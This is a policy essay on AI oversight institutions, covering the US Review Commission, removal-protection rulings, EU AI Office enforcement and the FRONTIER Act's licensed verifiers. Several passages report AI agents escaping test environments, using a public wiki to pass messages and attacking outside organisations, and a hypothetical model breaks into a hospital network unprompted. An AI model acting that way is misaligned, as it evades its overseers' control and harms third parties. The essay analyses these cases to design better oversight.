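Dividing the work raises the question of whose reading of an unclear rule should prevail. In the 1980s OSHA cited a steel company, CF&I, for giving 28 workers respirators that fitted too loosely to keep out cancer-causing fumes from coke ovens. OSHA read the rule it had cited as requiring a good fit. The Review Commission thought this requirement appeared only in a different rule, and threw out the citation.

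In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court held unanimously that when the Labor Department and the Commission read a rule differently and both readings are reasonable, courts should follow the department's. The department writes the rules and sees every problem its inspectors find, while the Commission sees only the cases that employers contest. The Court concluded that Congress wanted the Commission to act like a court, finding facts and checking whether the department's reading was reasonable, and not to make policy.

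Under *Martin*, only one of the two bodies sets policy, which removes much of the objection about incoherent policy. But the body that prosecutes a company also has the stronger say in what the rule means, and it may first announce its reading in the citation. A developer could learn during a case that "adequate monitoring" meant reading every session on its internal network. The Supreme Court did say in *Martin* that a lack of fair warning could count against the department's reading. In 2019 the Court also tightened the conditions for this kind of deference, so an agency's reading now prevails only if the rule is still unclear after a court has tried hard to interpret it. The simplest protection is to write clearer rules, which is difficult when nobody yet knows what adequate monitoring is.

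### What happened when the Commission lost its quorum

The Review Commission needs at least two members to decide anything. It has lacked that number since April 2023, according to National Law Review's *New Challenges Loom for OSHA and OSHRC Amid Quorum Issues* (2025). Its last member, Cynthia Attwood, retired in April 2025 when her term ended. Bloomberg Law's *Sole Safety Review Commissioner Retires, Halting Panel Functions* (2025) reported at least 32 stalled cases.

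For the next seven months the Commission had no commissioners, so it could not decide the cases already before it. New decisions by the administrative law judges became final after 30 days because there was no commissioner to direct review, and the losing side had to go straight to a court of appeals or give up. So a company that lost before a judge in June 2025 could get a court ruling sooner than one whose case had reached the Commission years earlier.

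The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare in October 2025, and he took office as chairman in November. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explained when he was confirmed that a single commissioner can direct cases for review but can't decide them. By taking up a case, a lone commissioner stops the judge's decision from becoming final, and the employer can leave the hazard uncorrected until a second commissioner arrives.

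The Commission began and ended July 2026 with 36 pending cases, with none added or decided, according to OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026). The first case listed in OSHRC's *Commissioners' Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026) had been waiting since October 2021, with all written arguments submitted. The missing quorum can't explain that whole delay, because the Commission had two members for the first year and a half. But two members can deadlock, and OSHRC acknowledges that important questions may then have to wait for a third.

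Thirty-six cases is few compared with the roughly 1,600 that employers contest each year, and most of the system kept working without the commissioners. But the cases that get stuck tend to be disputed ones whose decisions would have clarified the rules for everyone else. The same problem would affect an AI tribunal more, because it might hear only a handful of cases a year, and all of them could be of that kind.

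The Commission had also dropped to one member in 2019, as National Law Review's *Review Commission Down to One Commissioner* describes. Presidents and senators have little reason to hurry to fill seats on a body that most voters have never heard of. Congress could have avoided much of the trouble by letting members stay until their successors take office, or by sending a case to the court of appeals if the Commission hasn't decided it within, say, a year.

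Snare's appointment also shows that making a tribunal a separate agency does little to guarantee its independence. He came directly from the Labor Department, where, according to OSHRC, he had been acting solicitor and deputy solicitor since February 2025. The solicitor's office prosecutes OSHA's cases before the Commission. He knows the field well, having also spent 15 years at a law firm that represents employers. He can step aside from cases he supervised, but on a three-member body with a vacancy, that leaves the Commission unable to decide them. A tribunal for AI would draw on an even smaller pool of people, so it would need substitute members from the start.

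### Removal protection, from Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

A vacancy can stop a tribunal from deciding cases, and the power to dismiss its members can affect their decisions. For ninety years, American law limited that power at many agencies.

The limits rested on a dispute about William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner appointed by Herbert Hoover. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933 without giving a cause, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court had said in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it made an exception for the FTC, whose work it called partly judicial, partly legislative and not really executive. Congress later created many more agencies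 whose members had similar protection.

The Supreme Court later narrowed the exception. In 2010 it struck down part of the protection from removal at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, and in 2020 it struck down the protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

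On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six Supreme Court justices held that the statute allowing presidents to dismiss FTC commissioners only for cause is "contrary to the separation of powers enshrined in the Constitution". They also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the principle that a body with no executive power need not be subject to the president's power of removal.

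Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution grants executive power to a single president, officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, and the president must be able to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in court, and Roberts classed all three activities as executive. He added that independence from the president doesn't take an agency out of politics, because it tends to make the agency more dependent on Congress, whereas voters can at least blame a president.

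Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which two other justices joined, replied that the Constitution never mentions dismissal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating agencies of this kind since 1887. The historical argument is a matter for lawyers, but the accountability argument bears directly on safety review. It is fairly persuasive on policy questions, such as how much risk from AI the country should accept, but less so on whether one company's model broke a rule. Voters choose a president once every four years on dozens of issues, and few will know if he pressured an official about a particular test result, although the company will.

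*Slaughter* formally concerns only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. That would include the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

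### What is left for bodies that only adjudicate

The Review Commission is one of the purest examples of an adjudicative body, because it doesn't write safety rules, inspect anyone or bring cases. The statute lets presidents dismiss its members only for the same three causes that once limited the removal of FTC commissioners. Whether that protection survives *Slaughter* is unsettled, and there are decent arguments on both sides.

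In the Commission's favour, *Martin* had already described it as something close to a court. *Slaughter* also mentions, but does not overrule, *Wiener v. United States*, a 1958 decision that protected a member of a "solely adjudicatory body" from removal. That body ruled on compensation claims from people imprisoned or interned in the Second World War. The justices also expressly left open the question of judges on the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, specialised courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary.

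*Slaughter* counts against this because it classed the FTC's in-house adjudication as executive power, and stated more generally that an agency exercises such power whenever it enforces a law against private parties. The Review Commission orders employers to pay penalties and fix hazards, whereas the body in *Wiener* only handed out money. The dissenters asked why the specialised courts would be any safer under that reasoning, and the majority did not really answer.

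The argument against protection looks somewhat stronger, at least for a tribunal that can penalise companies. Presidents also haven't waited for a ruling. In early May 2026, weeks before the *Slaughter* ruling, the administration fired Moshe Marvit from the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the separate body that hears mine operators' challenges. Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that his dismissal would leave the commission without a quorum in August, when two other members' terms were due to expire.

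Administrative law judges may also lose their protection from dismissal. The law has long allowed agencies to dismiss them only for good cause, which another board has to confirm. The Justice Department said in February 2025 that it considered this arrangement unconstitutional, and the Congressional Research Service lists the judges among the officials whom *Slaughter* may affect. If they lose their protection, an agency head could fire a judge without good cause, even though section 554(d) would still bar prosecutors from supervising one.

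The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also insulate a tribunal with quorum rules, or by requiring more than a bare majority of votes, so that a president's party can't act alone. How well either rule works depends heavily on what happens when the tribunal does nothing. Suppose a five-member AI tribunal needs four votes to lift a halt, and a president who wants the model released dismisses two members who oppose him. The remaining three can't lift the halt, so it stays. If the law instead made each halt lapse after 60 days unless four members renewed it, the same two dismissals would allow the model to be released once the halt lapsed.

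Congress could also create a specialised AI court modelled on the Tax Court. It would have a stronger legal argument for removal protection than any other new body, but that argument would remain uncertain until the Supreme Court ruled on it.

### The executive order of February 2025

The president can supervise independent agencies without dismissing anyone. The executive order of 18 February 2025, which helped weaken the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's insulation, applies to independent agencies generally, and the statutory definition it uses lists the Review Commission by name. Agencies must submit their significant rules for review and consult White House offices on their priorities and strategic plans. The White House budget director sets performance standards for agency heads and can adjust how quickly an agency may spend its money to make the agency follow the president's policies.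 The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

Most of the order concerns rules and budgets, and a body like the Review Commission has little to do with either. The part that binds officials to the president's and the attorney general's reading of the law is more troubling for an adjudicator. For example, a developer's case might depend on whether a safety rule covers an internal prototype. If the attorney general had already said that the rule covers only released models, a commissioner who followed the order would have to accept that reading before hearing the arguments.

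The order makes sense for prosecutors, because the government should not argue two contradictory positions about the same statute. But a judge's job is to decide between positions, and the order doesn't clearly exempt people who do that job. A court of appeals could still correct the result if either side could afford to appeal.

### A halt order under each design

Suppose Congress has told an AI agency to stop the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk to computer networks outside the developer's control. On Tuesday the agency's testers report that a new model broke into a practice hospital network in 6 of 20 runs without being asked to. The developer plans to release the model on Friday and says that filters the testers had switched off would have blocked most of those attempts.

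| | One agency with a wall | Agency and separate tribunal | Agency and court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The agency's testers | The agency's testers | The agency's testers |
| Who can order the first halt | The agency's head | The agency's head, if the law allows immediate orders | A federal judge |
| Earliest effect | Tuesday | Tuesday, or months later if a challenge suspends the order | Probably Wednesday or Thursday |
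| Who decides whether it stands | An in-house judge, then the agency's head | The tribunal | The same judge, then a court of appeals |
| Whom the president can dismiss | The head | The head, and perhaps the tribunal's members | The head, but no judge |

In the single agency, the head reads the report on Tuesday and signs the order that afternoon. The developer asks for a hearing. An in-house judge takes two weeks, examines the filters, and finds that with them on, the model gets in only once in 200 runs. The staff appeal, and the case goes back to the head, who has to decide whether his own order was a mistake. *Withrow* suggests that this is constitutional. The head may be the person best able to judge whether once in 200 is acceptable, but the developer could reasonably doubt that he will consider the question with an open mind.

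If a separate tribunal hears challenges, much depends on whether filing one suspends the order. If Congress copied the workplace rule, a developer could file its challenge on Wednesday and release the model on Friday, and millions of people would already be using it by the time of the hearing. If anyone could download the model's files, a later win for the agency could not undo the release, because nobody can recall the copies. The mine rule suits AI better. An AI law could also borrow aviation's timetable. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the separate National Transportation Safety Board to lift the immediate effect. The Board must answer within five days and decide the whole case within 60 days.

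If the agency halts a model before hearing from the company, it will sometimes stop a safe one. Suppose it orders ten halts, seven of them justified, and a first review takes 14 days. Immediate orders cause 3 × 14 = 42 days of needless delay, while orders that wait for the review expose the public to 7 × 14 = 98 days of dangerous releases. Immediate orders are therefore better if a day of dangerous release does more than 42/98, or about 43%, as much harm as a day of needless delay. If only one halt in ten were justified, a day of dangerous release would have to be more than nine times as harmful. The case for immediate orders therefore depends on the agency being right fairly often, and a tribunal's rulings would be a good way to find out whether it is.

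A court is slower, but not by much. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day if the agency persuades them that serious harm is near, and can usually keep it in force for up to 28 days if they issued it without first hearing the developer. After that the agency needs a preliminary injunction, which requires a proper hearing. Most judges know little about AI agents and would lean on the two sides' experts. They can appoint a neutral expert of their own, if they can find one who doesn't work for a developer. (The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would provide for emergency orders too.)

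The designs differ most in how far a president can interfere. With a single agency, a president who wants the model released only has to persuade or replace the agency's head. With a tribunal, he can leave seats empty and, after *Slaughter*, perhaps dismiss its members. He can't dismiss federal judges, who hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them.

In all three designs, though, a judge or tribunal can hear a case only after someone who works for the president brings it. A friendly call to the agency's head could end the case before it began, and no court would see the test results. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1985 that even the Review Commission can't stop the Labor Department from withdrawing a citation. Separation of functions therefore protects developers from unfair halts much better than it protects the public when the agency fails to seek a halt that is needed.

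Workplace law has a partial remedy for this. If the Labor Department arbitrarily refuses to go to court over an imminent danger, the workers at risk can ask a judge to make it act. These suits are hard to win, and in 2021 a federal court dismissed one that meatpacking workers in Pennsylvania had brought during the pandemic. An AI law could broaden the remedy by letting a hospital or a state attorney general ask for a halt, but they would first have to know about the 6 runs out of 20. That is a reason to require the testers to publish their results on a fixed date, whatever the agency's head decides to do about them.

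## The European Commission as investigator and judge

The European Union separates investigators from judges less than American law usually does. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can investigate the developer of a general-purpose AI model, decide whether it has broken the rules, restrict the model and fine the company. The Commission is the EU's executive, so it also proposes laws, negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry.

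### The AI Office

The AI Office does this work inside the Commission. It has its own name and staff but no separate legal personality. The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission (as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*). A company challenging the office in court must therefore sue the Commission.

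The office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Unlike AISI in Britain, the office doesn't need a developer's consent to test a model.

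### From a request for information to a fine

A case can start with the office's own suspicions, an incident report or a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build products on someone else's model and think the model's developer is breaking the rules. A full case has four stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What the company can contest |
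|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission | The deadline; any formal decision, in court |
| Evaluation of the model | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | The experts' independence; the decision demanding access, in court |
| Request to reduce a risk or restrict the model | The Commission | The planned measure, unless the matter is too urgent; the decision, in court |
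| Fine | The Commission | The preliminary findings, in writing; the decision and the amount, in court |

Suppose the office suspects that a developer has understated how often its agents escape their test environments. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the logs. The Commission has to say why it wants them, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. If it makes the request by letter rather than by formal decision, the developer may be unable to challenge it in court until the Commission fines it for not answering.

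If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or have outside experts do so. *Article 92* mentions access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, also lets the Commission demand the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers tried. This is the "employee-like access" that Altman promised outside evaluators, but here developers face a legal penalty for refusing it.

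When the Commission chooses an expert, it has to consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous year. The developer under evaluation can object to the choice, but the Commission judges the objection. It may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

At the third stage, *Article 93* lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure: compliance with a neglected duty, steps to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. A company that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the text doesn't repeat this condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

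The developer can also offer its own remedy during talks with the office, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. This is often the quickest way to get a fault fixed, but because the talks are private, outsiders may learn little about how serious the fault was.

The Commission must let a company present its arguments before imposing a measure on it, as RGPD's *Article 94* explains. The Act borrows this right from EU product law, which gives companies at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent. In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings, if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. But the Act's articles on information requests, evaluations, measures and fines don't mention such emergency orders. A developer might therefore argue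 that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature hadn't granted, even though a committee of member states supported the rules.

At the last stage, the European Commission can use *Article 101* to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it saw a 10% chance of paying that maximum, the expected cost would be €60 million, which wouldn't deter it from skipping a safety delay that would cost €100 million in sales. A ban from the European market could cost it far more.

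The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The rules don't provide for an oral hearing, but companies in competition cases can ask for one before an official who isn't part of the investigating team. A company accused under the AI Act can see the documents that the findings mention. Only its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the rest without redactions, and none of them can see the Commission's internal papers.

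### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The Commission chose them after a public call for people with a doctorate or equivalent experience who were independent from AI developers (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four fifths of them to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The members recommend a chair, whom the Commission appoints, and the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat.

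Experts serve for two years. The Commission can dismiss those who no longer meet the conditions on independence and confidentiality, but it has no right under the rules to dismiss someone for an unwelcome opinion. It can still decline to renew an expert's appointment, as OpenAI's leadership can for members of its Safety Advisory Group.

The panel's main power is to send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. A majority of all members must vote for the alert, which means 31 at full strength, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The European Commission's *Article 90* says that the Commission "may" then use its powers. An alert can therefore justify an evaluation but can't compel one or stop a release. The panel can also request information from a developer if a third of its members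 support this, but the office decides whether to pass the request on.

Two smaller rules weaken the panel. The Commission pays experts for tasks the office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative work unpaid. The list of documents the secretariat must publish includes opinions and recommendations but not alerts, so the Commission could ignore an alert without the public learning that it existed. It would help if the Commission had to answer each alert in writing within a month and publish both documents after removing anything dangerous.

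The panel has the same shortage of unconnected specialists as everyone else in this field. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists members including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's paid evaluators. The independence rule covers an expert's own job and contracts with a developer, but doesn't expressly cover contracts held by the expert's organisation. However, members' declarations of interest are public, and the Commission can keep members off tasks in which they have a conflict.

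### Promotion, trade and enforcement

The European Commission has promised an "innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act. The AI Office has invited European AI companies to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt digital technology. The title of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI, includes "tech sovereignty", which roughly means making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

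These roles could bias enforcement in either direction. An American developer may fear that the Commission will restrict its model partly to help a European rival such as Mistral, while a European citizen may fear that it will go easy on an American company to avoid tariffs. In September 2025 the Commission held back a fine on Google over its advertising business. Press reports said that the trade commissioner had objected because the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so the objection didn't prevent it, but the Commission had still considered trade in a case unrelated to cars.

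The Commission's defenders could say that its structure provides some separation of functions. Officials investigate, the Commission's lawyers check the draft, and the 27 commissioners normally take the final decision on a major case. Most commissioners will have had no part in the investigation, so they are less likely to be attached to it. But they are politicians with other goals, including the commissioner responsible for trade. Giving them the decision therefore reduces bias from attachment to the investigation but increases bias from those other goals.

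Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act does not set the same requirement for the AI Office. The EU treaties require commissioners to be independent and forbid them to take instructions from any government. That rule protects a case from pressure by the French or US government, but not from a colleague inside the Commission who wants to delay it until after a trade summit.

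### What the Court of Justice can correct

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces the Act's text, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. If the decision imposes a fine, the judges can check the Commission's reasoning and also cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2011 that an authority may fine a company it has investigated if a court can fully review the decision. European law therefore reaches much the same result as *Withrow* did in the United States, but it relies more on court review after the decision.

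That review can be slow. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominance in computer chips. A lower EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024, fifteen years after the original decision.

A company that sues over a Commission decision must still comply with it in the meantime, because suing doesn't suspend the decision. If the Commission ordered a model withdrawn from the market, the developer could ask a judge to suspend the order, but it would have to show that waiting for a ruling would cause serious and irreparable harm, and lost sales alone are rarely enough. This is good for safety if the Commission is right, but if it is wrong, the model may be obsolete by the time the developer wins.

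### Proposals for a separate EU agency

The European Parliament's version of the AI Act, adopted in June 2023, would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. That office would mostly have advised and coordinated national authorities, so the Parliament was not proposing an independent judge. In the final negotiations, the Parliament and the member states gave the work to the Commission, with much stronger powers over general-purpose models.

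Supporters of an agency can point to the European Securities and Markets Authority, a separate EU agency that supervises and fines the companies that rate bonds. When it suspects a serious breach, it appoints an investigating officer who has had no part in supervising the company. Its board, whose members do not negotiate tariffs for the EU, then decides the case without that officer.

Since 1958 the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to other bodies, and deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to sell involves a lot of discretion. The Court has relaxed this limit. In 2014 it let the EU's securities agency keep an emergency power to ban certain trades, but mainly because the law set tight conditions on using that power. Lawmakers would find it hard to write such conditions for AI risks.

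A better argument for the Commission is that a new agency would take years to set up. The Commission proposed an EU anti-money-laundering agency in 2021, and that agency is due to begin supervising companies directly in 2028. An AI agency proposed in early 2027 would, on the same timetable, start work in about 2034. AI companies might also find it easier to capture a small agency that dealt only with them than a large institution with many other concerns.

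*EU AI Act unpacked 11*, by the law firm Freshfields, argues that developers can expect more certainty because the Commission alone handles their fines. This is a reason not to split the job among 27 countries, but any single agency would offer the same certainty.

I think a separate agency would be better in the long run, because the people making the decisions would not also be responsible for tariffs. The Commission could get part of that benefit much sooner by appointing an investigating officer, as the securities agency does, and adding the independent hearing official it already uses in competition cases. Even with both changes, the trade commissioner would still vote on the final decision.

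### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first information requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August. The office asked some companies, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

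OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said two days later that it had an incident report. But the Commission wouldn't say when the report had arrived, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the public did. If the Commission published such dates, outsiders could see whether companies report incidents as promptly as the Act requires.

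On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was an unfortunate remark, because the Commission may later have to judge impartially whether those providers broke the law.

The Commission has also been reducing its dependence on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test models itself. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, a separate body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

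On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office took the panel's advice and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The panel may therefore have more influence through ordinary advice than through formal alerts. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

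In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone or restricted a model over the incidents.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

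The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far it reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and this exemption might cover the internal prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

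A Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Under this reading, whether the Act applies depends partly on luck. If two developers ran the same careless test and only one of their models got out and affected the EU market, only that model's developer would come under the Act, although both took the same risk.

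Article 55 provides a better argument because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from the models' development as well as their use. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, both careless developers broke the rules. However, Article 55 concerns models that are on the market or heading there, and a developer could argue that a purely internal prototype was neither.

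Whichever argument it uses, the Commission will be the first to rule on how far its own powers extend, and one of its officials has already given the press an answer. The Court of Justice could correct a mistake, but probably years later.

### Slow cases and American pressure

The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, since 2023, and its record gives some idea of what to expect. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fines against three companies, Temu, AliExpress and X. Critics call this hesitant. The Commission answers that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes. This defence is reasonable for a website that confuses its users,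 but less reassuring for an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

American pressure could slow these cases further. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could escalate tensions with Washington. No public evidence shows that this has changed how the Commission is handling either case. But if the proceedings slip to January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the investigators needed more time to read the replies or a trade official asked them to wait.

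## Licensed private verifiers or an agency: the FRONTIER Act and state laws

The European Commission investigates and judges AI developers itself. A bill in the US Congress would leave much of that work to private firms, which the government would license as independent verification organizations. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

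Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The House sent it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no further step in September, when MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled. The bill had not become law by December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

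### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing power used, revenue and AI spending. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of every tier below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model by its launch; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
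| Large frontier developer | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; have an outside audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier |

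The sponsors want the strictest rules to apply to only a few companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin describes the targets as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

The revenue test is a strange way to find them. A laboratory could raise $15 billion from investors, spend $12 billion on training, and sell almost nothing because it keeps its best models for its own research. It would never need a licensed verifier, even though the bill otherwise treats internal use as important. Spending $12 billion on training shows that a company can afford a verifier, just as high revenue does.

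The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which protects small companies from a gradual extension of the rules. But as training methods improve, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power, and only Congress could extend the law to models below the thresholds.

### Following a framework and having a good one

The bill requires two outside judgments. An annual auditor judges whether a developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework, while a licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the practices around it are adequate.

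Suppose a developer's framework includes a 200-question written biology exam. If a model scores above 70%, the developer must add filters that block requests for help with pathogens. A new model scores 64%, so the developer launches it without filters. The auditor confirms that the staff gave the right exam, marked it correctly and acted on the score, then reports full compliance.

The verifier examines the exam itself and finds that it tests textbook knowledge, while an attacker mostly needs help when an experiment goes wrong. In a small laboratory trial, beginners using the model fix failed experiments twice as often as beginners without it. She reports that the framework is inadequate. Both reports are correct, but people would learn about the danger only from hers.

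A compliance audit on its own also rewards vague promises, which are hard to break. The bill reduces this problem by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

The verifier would see far more than most evaluators do now. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best outside assessments of AI don't draw extensively on non-public information, as is standard for audits in older industries. The bill would require a very large developer to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to narrow security rules. Industry critics objected to a June draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

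Once a verifier has access, someone still has to decide how deep its review should go. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The bill leaves that decision to regulations and each verifier's plan, so two companies with a verifier's approval might have had very different reviews.

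### What counts as acceptable risk

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

This standard can be lax. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits but has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, well below the benefits, so the model meets the bill's standard. It would do so even if its developer declined to add a $100 million filter that would halve the chance of disaster and so prevent $10 billion in expected damage. A better rule would also require any safeguard that costs much less than the expected harm it prevents.

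The standard also requires verifiers to estimate a model's benefits, which they aren't especially good at. An expert in AI hacking can estimate how often a model breaks into a network, but will probably have to rely on the developer to estimate how much it will help medicine or business. A developer could pass by making the model's benefits look larger, without making it any safer.

### After a bad report

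A verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. This prevents the developer from negotiating over a draft that the government hasn't seen. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response in writing, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is good enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

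If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must report this within seven days. The requirement matters when a model changes after its review, as Boeing's MCAS software did.

The Belfer Center's study of evaluation reports found few public responses to serious findings and recommended this kind of duty to respond. But the bill doesn't penalize a developer for honestly answering that it won't make the recommended changes. Its penalties, up to $1 million a day, apply to a developer that has no verifier, blocks access or gives a misleading answer. The Commerce Department could close part of this gap, because the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

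The developer also doesn't need the verifier's approval before launching a model. IAPP's *A view from DC* made this point about the June draft, which relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over release. The July bill provides for emergency orders, but otherwise a company could receive its verifier's objections months after launching a model.

### Who licenses the verifiers

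A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the official would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal. Licensing private firms would therefore still leave safety review open to political influence, though less directly, through decisions about who may do the reviewing.

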